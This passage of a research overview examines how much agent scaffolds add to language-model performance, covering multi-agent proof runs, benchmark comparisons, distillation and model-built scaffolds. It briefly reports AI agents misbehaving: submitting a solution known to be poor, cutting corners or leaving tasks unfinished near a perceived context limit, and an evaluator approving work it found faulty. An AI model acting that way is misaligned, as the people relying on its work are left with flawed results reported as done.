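The second team also started with much more material. It received a list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 intermediate steps toward it), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved.

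*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the team organised itself. Within ten minutes, the lead had set up database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It first put 16 or 17 agents on each statement. After 27 minutes the team had proved three, so the lead postponed the 47 that looked hardest and moved almost all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

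Over time, the helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers divided it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

This run shows that a newer model can work without a specialised platform, at least with a good list of milestones. The agents may still have needed what the platform provided, since during the run they built a database and a tree of subtasks that did much the same job as Prove2Me's graph. The model, the number of agents, the scaffold and the starting material all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the faster result.

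### Why the study and the large projects disagree

The token budgets are hardly comparable. Kim and colleagues gave a whole team 4,800 tokens per task. The second Fermat team wrote about 2 million tokens per agent, and its 2 billion output tokens would cost $80,000 at the list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a team shares a small fixed budget, every message leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. In the large projects, each new agent had its own budget.

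Comparing a team and a single agent at equal token counts also leaves out time. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need nearly eight months to write 2 billion tokens. A team can therefore be the only practical way to finish a job within days, even if it uses its tokens no better than a single agent.

Another experiment by Anthropic separates some of these effects. A team of 45 agents running Mythos Preview searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared its findings on a forum. The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token. Much of this advantage came from the team's freedom to choose where to look. About half of its discoveries lay outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search, and within those parts the two methods found about the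 same number of flaws per token.

The large projects also suited teams unusually well. Work on a proof divides into lemmas and work on a compiler into separate failing tests, and in both cases a program could check whether a piece was finished. Without such a check, an agent may build on another agent's mistake. The fantasy game project had plenty of agents and time, but no test of whether the game was fun to play.

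Companies also choose which projects to publicise. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes thousands of agents that worked on a web browser for a week at the coding company Cursor. Almost all of the code they produced ran, though the company never intended it for outside use. Such a result shows that a team can do something once, but not how often it would succeed. Anthropic and Carlini do mention earlier failures, which makes their accounts more informative than a success alone. But neither the Fermat runs nor the compiler project included a comparison with a single agent given the same total budget, so they cannot show how much of the result came from teamwork.

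## How much the scaffold adds when the model is held fixed

Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two Fermat runs. To measure how much the scaffold adds, researchers keep the model fixed. They either run it in several scaffolds and compare the scores, or work out how much extra training would have produced the same improvement as the scaffold.

### Converting a gain into training compute

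To compare techniques across benchmarks, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each improvement into training compute, because ten points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten points on a programming test. It calculates this compute-equivalent gain in four steps.

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
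2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide the two. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 54%. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, gaining the same 14 points through training alone would take about five times as much compute (10^(14/20) ≈ 5). The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 5.

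The result depends heavily on how much scores improve with training. If a tenfold increase in training added only five points, the same scaffold would have a gain of 10^(14/5), or about 630. A very large gain can therefore mean that the scaffold is very good or that scores on the test barely improve with more training.

Published results rarely cover enough model sizes to draw such a curve, so Davidson and colleagues often estimated a lower bound instead. If a small model with a technique beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. The table gives four of their estimates.

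| Technique | Evidence | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | On several tests, it helped PaLM-62B more than enlarging the model to 540B | Above 9 | Up to 10 times |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | A 6B version of GPT-3 beat the 175B version on GSM8K | Above 26 | About 200 times |
| LATS, the tree-search agent | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval | Above 10 | About 80 times |
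| 1,000 times as many samples | A 300M version of the programming model AlphaCode beat the 9B version | Above 100 | 1,000 times as many samples |

The figure of 80 for LATS comes from five options at each of eight levels, with two model calls per option. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the gain of 10 relies on outside estimates and is less certain.

Even with a gain of 10, LATS is an expensive substitute for a better model. If developers enlarge the model and its training data together, ten times the training compute allows about three times as many parameters, which makes each token about three times as expensive to produce. LATS costs 80 times as much per problem as a single answer. It makes sense for someone with a few hard problems and no stronger model available, because 80 times the price of one answer is still far less than the cost of training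 a model, which was about $50 million for GPT-4.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may report a selection of benchmarks that favors their techniques. Some estimates rest on two data points, including the estimate of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA. The newest model is GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, and chain of thought already showed smaller gains on the more recent models in their appendix.

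The measure also doesn't work for much of what agents do. A language model without a scaffold cannot edit a file or run an experiment, so there is no baseline score. For such tasks, researchers have to compare one scaffold with another.

### Swapping scaffolds under one model

GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reports a test of five models in three scaffolds, with the hypotheses and analysis plan published in advance. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with the models' reasoning modes switched off.

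The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures leave out runs that hit a particular software error, and the last column counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, errors counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
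| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. The software error affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting the affected runs as failures understates how well those scaffolds perform, but excluding the runs may overstate it, because the error arose when a model fetched web pages, and questions that need many pages are probably harder than average.

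The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct came with a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The two scaffolds without the browser raised Opus's odds of a right answer by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools may explain much of its gap. Gemini's results are cleaner evidence of the scaffold's effect because they compare two scaffolds with the same tools. Gemini scored 86.0% on Level 2 when it wrote a plan first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater.

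More structure did not always help. When Haiku wrote a plan first, it scored 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold when errors count as wrong. Where the more elaborate scaffolds did better, it was not because they used more tool calls or tokens. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 written tokens per attempt, while the others averaged six to nine calls and about 3,000 tokens.

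In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested longer jobs, such as building a board game in stages. They ran six models on ten scenarios in their own scaffold and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits for building agents.

| Model | Own scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
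| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's toolkit. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage and suggest that Anthropic trained the model and designed the toolkit to suit each other. But GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's toolkit, a difference too small to tell us much with only ten scenarios. The models' ranking also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by almost seven points in the first column and trails it by almost 18 in the second.

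An even larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using its code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and ran three models on the new version's 39 tasks. Each model ran in its maker's own coding agent (Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code) and in two open-source agents, OpenCode and CORE-Agent.

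| Model | Maker's coding agent | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so how well a scaffold works depends on the model. Reasoning settings differed between some runs, which makes the comparison less reliable, but Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with reasoning switched off.

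A scaffold can change how a model works. In the logs, GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 1% of runs with Codex and 56% with CORE-Agent. Reading the chart usually worked when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Agents also succeeded 95% of the time when they fixed the specific fault in a program, compared with 68% when they rewrote the program from scratch. They made direct fixes in 82% of cases with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent.

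### Choosing the best scaffold with hindsight

If different scaffolds solve different problems, the number of problems solved by at least one of them shows what the model can do with the best of those scaffolds for each problem. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at five leading open-source scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the five together solved 184. Hao and colleagues call the difference of 37 "scaffold-fixable headroom". Only 52 problems were solved by all five.

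That name is too optimistic, because to solve all 184 problems a user would have to know in advance which of the five scaffolds to trust on each one. It may also be impossible to combine the strengths of all five in a single scaffold, since an instruction that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

Luck also inflates the combined total, because five scaffolds get five attempts. Imagine five equally good scaffolds that always solve 46 of the 300 problems, solve another 143 half the time and never solve the rest. Each would solve about 118 in one run. Together they would solve

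46 + 143 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 185

and all five would solve about 50 of the same problems. These figures almost match the real ones, although the imaginary scaffolds do not differ at all. The real scaffolds did differ, since the best solved 147 and the others between 102 and 119, a lead too large for luck in this model. But some or all of the 37 extra problems might have fallen to the best scaffold if it had simply tried again. Repeated attempts by one agent solved many more problems in Brown and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark. A fair test would compare five different scaffolds with five runs of the best one.

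The same caution applies to CORE-Bench. Choosing the best scaffold for each task with hindsight gives both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%. Opus 4.5 failed four, seven and seven of the 39 tasks in its three scaffolds. If those failures had fallen on tasks at random, the expected number that defeated all three would be

39 × (4/39) × (7/39) × (7/39) ≈ 0.13

so a perfect combined score is what chance alone would usually produce. OpenCode and CORE-Agent also disagreed on 12 tasks with this model, despite their equal scores. They shared only one failure, again about what chance predicts. The logs leave little doubt that some failures came from the scaffold, but the combined score cannot tell how many.

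Improving one scaffold and testing it on new tasks gives a more realistic estimate of how much a better scaffold can add. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the logs of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and rewrite the smaller model's prompts, tools and stored advice, using around 20 practice tasks per field. On separate test tasks, the resulting scaffolds averaged 66.2%, while three general-purpose methods designed by people averaged 59% to 60%. The new scaffolds beat the best of those methods by 12.5 points on problems with NumPy, a library for numerical work, but by under two points on each of two software projects from SWE-bench Verified.

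### Tests that found little difference

In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with the coding agents that AI companies sell. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before every action, Triframe calls the model once for advice, several times to propose actions, and again to rate the proposals, then carries out the best one.

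METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. It compared them using bootstrap samples, which are made by redrawing the results at random many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if either of those two was better, it was probably Triframe.

Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements from the commercial scaffolds either.

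Those scaffolds were at some disadvantage because companies design them for a person who checks in on the work, and these runs had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more. In one run, Opus in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan before finding that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's integration with the two products was also rough in places, and it did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better. According to the comparison, that version was unlikely to more than double the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be useful.

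The scaffold mattered even less in an experiment on scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with the same two scaffolds, in eight scientific fields and over more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability, measured with a separate set of questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The field and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

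Such percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. Suppose three models average 30%, 50% and 70%, and switching scaffolds moves every score by four points. The variance between models is 267 and the variance between scaffolds is 4, so the scaffold's share is 1.5%. If the models averaged 48%, 50% and 52%, the same four points would account for 60% of the variance. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models of very different ability using two similar scaffolds, ReAct and a loop with structured tool calls. Their 1.5% is a fair measure of the choice between those two loops, but it is weak evidence about teams, search or better tools.

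Their other experiment bears more directly on what scaffolds can do. Before each run, they copied steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's history, which is more help than any ordinary scaffold could give. In fields with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps were enough to raise the usual score. In harder fields, such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This supports the view that the model limits performance on some tasks, at least for these three models.

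### Why the results differ

The largest gaps tend to include one scaffold that suits the model badly. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap on CORE-Bench shrinks to ten points, or four tasks, without CORE-Agent. METR compared competent scaffolds with each other, and preliminary measurements suggested that it had used the better of its own two for each model. A bad scaffold can therefore lower a model's score a great deal, but switching between good ones often changes little. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified when little effort went into bringing out its ability and 62.2% when much more did.

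Some of the gain from a good scaffold comes from mundane fixes. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents often saved their code changes in a way that left the grader with an empty file. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than two points. A scaffold that already has such checks has less room to improve.

How much the scaffold adds also depends on the task. On many programming jobs, a model with a command line can read files, run tests and correct itself, whatever scaffold surrounds it. Performance on GAIA depends more on how an agent searches the web, so changing its tools can change the score a lot. Kim and colleagues' agent teams likewise improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

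Token budgets may also explain part of the disagreement. Starace's agents wrote only a few thousand tokens per question with reasoning switched off, so a separate planning call may have supplied thinking that a reasoning model does anyway. METR allowed millions of tokens, which gives an agent in a simple loop time to notice a mistake and try something else. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has yet varied the budget while holding the models, scaffolds and tasks constant across these two settings.

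Noise can make equally good scaffolds appear to differ. If three such scaffolds each have a standard error of five points, and their errors are independent, the best will beat the worst by about 8.5 points on average. Using the same questions for all three, as Starace did, makes this false gap smaller. But the difference between best and worst can never be negative, so a range of likely values just above zero, like GPT-5.5's, is weak evidence of a real effect. METR found no significant difference, but its test may have missed a modest one.

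*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain how scaffolds can matter a lot for particular results and little on average. The study analysed results from 22 benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences and how much comes from the test conditions. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same under new conditions, and 0 means it is all noise. On the nine benchmarks in the main analysis, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84.

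Hardy and colleagues also introduced inter-scaffold reliability, which measures whether two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks. With a large number of tasks, it approaches

M / (M + I)

where M is the variance between the models' average abilities and I is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

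Scaffolds often changed which tasks an agent solved without raising its total score. The analysis estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. This is consistent with the pairs on CORE-Bench that had equal scores but different failures, and comparing total scores, as METR did, can therefore miss a real effect on individual tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because extra tasks don't average out the advantage a model gets from a scaffold that suits it.

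CORE-Bench Hard had the highest inter-scaffold reliability, yet Nadgir and colleagues found that changing the scaffold reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on its corrected version. This is probably because the two results compare different sets of models. The reliability estimate covers 34 model configurations, many of them far apart in ability, which makes M large. Among a few strong models with nearly equal abilities, M is small, and a change of scaffold can easily change which model ranks first.

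## Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Chain of thought began as a phrase that people added to prompts, and developers later trained models to reason in writing without the phrase. Other scaffolds may become unnecessary in the same way. When a procedure makes a model more reliable, developers train later models on the results, and those models no longer need a program to enforce the procedure. In a May 2024 essay, the blogger Beren argued that the core model limited agents, that better scaffolds seemed unable to fix this, and that learning from experience looked more promising than designing thinking loops by hand.

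### How training absorbs a scaffold

The most direct way to reduce a model's need for scaffolding is distillation. Developers record everything a model writes inside a scaffold, then train a second model, the student, to produce the whole record and the answer in one go.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested how well this works on competition mathematics. In their largest scaffold, Qwen3-1.7B writes 64 separate solutions. It then reads these in groups of four and writes one new solution for each group, leaving 16, then four, then one. These 85 calls reached 43.6% accuracy, compared with about 31% for a single call. Students of the same size levelled off at about 36%. Training more of the student's weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

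A small student may be unable to fit the scaffold's whole computation into one answer. On a map of one-way streets with 1,000 junctions, for example, looking up whether a street leads directly from one junction to another is trivial. A scaffold can find out whether any route leads from A to B by asking the model at most a million such questions and keeping a list of the junctions reached so far. Gai and colleagues contrast this with a transformer that writes only a few steps. The theorems on chain of thought imply that such a transformer probably cannot answer the route question for every map.

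This limit does not apply to reasoning models, which can write long chains and could keep the list in them. In another of Gai and colleagues' experiments, small models learned to work through arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps. Models trained to write only the early steps did far better with a scaffold than without one, while those trained to write 19 or 20 steps did equally well either way. Training can therefore make a scaffold unnecessary if the model has enough parameters or writes enough steps.

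Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold can teach a model habits such as testing code before submitting it, without recorded answers to copy. But some habits may work only in that scaffold. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in either one scaffold or three, using both recorded examples and reinforcement learning, then tested it in all three.

| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
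|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training a model only in ZeroClaw raised its score there by 13.5 points, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two scaffolds it was not trained in. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model to keep, in its usual scaffold, abilities that variants of that scaffold had brought out. The model still outscored models trained with other methods in two outside scaffolds, but scored lower there than in its own. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trains across many small scaffolds with different prompts, tools and ways of managing context to avoid this dependence.

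Longer context windows make some scaffolding unnecessary. An agent that can read its whole history does not need a summary of it, although it still has to find the relevant parts.

### A plain agent against elaborate scaffolds

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much scaffolding still helps on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions in which the agent has to train the most accurate machine-learning model it can. Many scaffolds for this work were built when language models could only return text, so an outer program ran the code, reported errors and managed a tree of attempts.

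Giving the model direct access to files and a command line helped far more than anything else. Once it had this access, four ways of searching through possible solutions did not differ significantly in their results. Brilliantov and colleagues then let the model work in one 24-hour session and direct its own search. The resulting agent, Malena, won medals in 56% of the competitions in one set of tests. Adding subagents lowered this to 45%, and running three copies that could message each other lowered it to 33%.

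Malena also did well against four published scaffolds that ran the same model on the same hardware. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a tree-search scaffold called MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, though the difference in medals could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that weaker models still need extra structure.

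Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training inside coding agents has replaced much of what scaffolds used to supply. Results from DeepSeek's V4 models give this some support. The preview versions did about equally well with and without direct access to the computer, but the final versions, which had much more training as coding agents, did clearly better with it.

Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other scaffolds, although they also fixed bugs in those and tried alternative settings for two of them. Malena still has a small scaffold, which supplies tools for running background jobs and prompts the model to continue whenever it stops. Its single long session is expensive because every call includes the earlier history. With GLM 5.2, tokens cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for a scaffold that regularly started fresh sessions.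 Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026, Anthropic described a scaffold that uses three agents to turn a request of one to four sentences into a complete web application. An Anthropic engineer built the scaffold, then removed parts of it as new models arrived.

- The planner expands the request into a product specification. It leaves out most technical details, since a mistake there would affect all the later work.
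- The generator writes the application in sprints, with one feature in each.
- The evaluator opens the application in a browser, clicks through it like a user and grades it on several criteria. If any grade is too low, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. One sprint had 27 such conditions.

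The engineer first compared this scaffold with a single agent by asking both to make a program for designing retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked convincing, but its games did not respond to the player. The scaffold planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

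The engineer first tried to make the scaffold cheaper by cutting it drastically, but the results got worse and it was unclear which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 was released during this process.

| Part | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context window filled | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
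| Sprints | Models lost coherence on long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without them |
| Evaluator | The generator missed bugs and left features unfinished | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |
| Planner | The generator built too few features | Kept |

The evaluator was useful only for work at the limit of the generator's ability. The test applications were close to that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do much of the same work reliably, so checking that work mostly added cost.

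The evaluator still helped on a harder project, a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build. It found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. The evaluator became this strict only after several rounds of adjustment. In early tests, it identified real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work.

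This is one engineer's judgement of a few builds. The sprints also disappeared around the time the model changed, so the case does not show whether Opus 4.5 needed them.

### Context anxiety

A stronger model can also need scaffolding that its predecessors did not. Anthropic's resets, for example, were meant to fix context anxiety. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, says Sonnet 4.5 was the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. The model cut corners or left tasks incomplete near what it took to be the limit, and it consistently underestimated how much room remained.

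Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also found that the model behaved as if it had plenty of room when they enabled a window of one million tokens but never used more than 200,000.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to itself in files without being asked. Cognition tried letting these notes replace Devin's own memory system, but the notes left out important details and performance fell. Devin's planning improved by 18% with the new model, but only after Cognition had rebuilt much of Devin around it.

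After Opus 4.5 made the resets "dead weight", Anthropic designed its hosted agent service on the assumption that any scaffold will go out of date. The interfaces between the scaffold, the event log and the computer that runs the code stay the same, so developers can replace the scaffold without rebuilding the rest.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

OpenAI's mathematical work became less dependent on people and teams of agents during 2026. In February, people still interacted by hand with models working on ten research problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026). A later effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts that effort with the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on October 6, nearly all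 of which came from one agent answering one prompt.

The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. Each result took an average of three hours of computation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the prompt included an instruction to solve the problem fully even if it was "open". Most results came from a single prompt, but the work on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important results in the collection, was among the few exceptions.

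This is strong evidence that a model can do research-level mathematics without an elaborate outer program. But a prompt can also contain scaffolding. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind an earlier OpenAI proof was there to make the model put in enough effort. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the company did not release the prompts for the October results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance they contained. The results also do not show whether a team of agents would have solved more of the 4,000 problems.

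### Where stronger models gain more

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that scaffolds can become either less or more useful as models improve, depending on the task. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, and in OpenCode, a full coding product.

On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair existing software, OpenCode added about 6 points to the weakest Qwen model's score but only 2.7 to the strongest model's. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it.

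The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch. Only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

Hu and colleagues then added individual parts to mini-SWE-agent. Subagents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design, lowered the score. Compaction also lowered it, by 4.9 points, because the agent lost details it needed later.

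Repairing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine, and developers have probably trained models heavily on such tasks. Recreating a program is a longer and less familiar task. Training may therefore replace the scaffolding for tasks that developers concentrate on, while strong models may still benefit from a richer scaffold on other tasks. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes and cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300, so their results may overstate how much the newest models need OpenCode.

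A shrinking gain can also mean that there are fewer failures left to fix. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. That is 29% fewer failures with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer one. Measured this way, the benefit still declined, but proportionally less than it did in points.

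Anthropic's engineer expects the set of useful scaffolds to change rather than shrink as models improve. The company's hosted service originally gave each agent a single computer because earlier models could not manage several. With later models, the single computer limited what agents could do. Other evidence is mixed. On the harder GAIA questions, the strongest Claude model had the widest gap between its best and worst scaffolds. But Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helps less as a single agent improves.

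Even if stronger models need less scaffolding overall, they may still need a suitable scaffold, because changing the scaffold can reverse how models rank. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found this.

### Scaffolds designed by models

Redesigning a scaffold for every new model takes a lot of work, and models can now do part of it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea through several systems. DSPy (2023) tunes the prompts in a pipeline that a person has laid out. ADAS (2024) has a "meta-agent" invent whole agents and write them as code. Meta-Harness (2026) searches for better scaffold code using earlier versions, their logs and their scores.

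In August 2026, Qian and colleagues tested how much a scaffold written by one model, the builder, could help another, the target. The builder received instructions, code for calling the target and 195 practice questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on the practice questions, studied the mistakes and revised it. The researchers then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions about what story characters believe or want.

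The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, which had an average accuracy of 0.49 without a scaffold. In one test, it built a scaffold for itself.

| Builder | Coding tool | Accuracy with scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Other models | Codex | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Cursor | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Other models | Cursor | 0.75 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.5 was the best builder, with an average of 0.88 and a best run of 0.91. A scaffold designed by people still did slightly better, at 0.94.

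Most of the improvement came from code that worked out the answers, not from better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. Suppose Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Ben then moves the ball to a box. A short program that records who was in the room can work out that Anna will look in the basket. The best scaffolds used such programs for most questions, and the top run answered 86% of all questions without any reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. The study is therefore good evidence that models can find patterns in a set of tasks and turn them into software, but weak evidence that they can improve another model's reasoning.

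Qian and colleagues also tried five of the builders on a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its accuracy rose by 0.11, from 0.76 to 0.87, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose by 0.26 with the same builders. The proportional drop in errors was similar, at 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. But nearly all of Gemini's gain came from one of the four question sets, which simple rules could largely solve. The scaffold made Gemini less accurate in nine of 20 combinations of builder and question set, which never happened with GPT-5.4-mini.

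Some automatically designed scaffolds work for models other than the one used to develop them. *MemoHarness* (2026) developed a scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex and tested it on six other models, all of which improved on Terminal-Bench by between 4 and 23 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) starts with a working program that contains no strategy and adds code as the agent fails at tasks. The code takes over recurring decisions, leaving the model to handle those that depend on the meaning of a particular task.

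Designing a scaffold that helps with new tasks is harder. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) developed scaffolds on one group of Terminal-Bench tasks and tested them on another, where the three models averaged 63.2% with both the original and the developed scaffolds. HarnessCompass reported a gain on new tasks, from 70.2% to 73.6% with Sonnet 4.6, but it started from a scaffold that offered only a command line, which left more room for improvement. Qian and colleagues' practice questions came from the same four sets as their test questions, so a rule that worked on the practice questions usually worked on the test. Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks have much less in common, so a fix for one may not help with another.

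## How unused scaffolding could create a capability overhang

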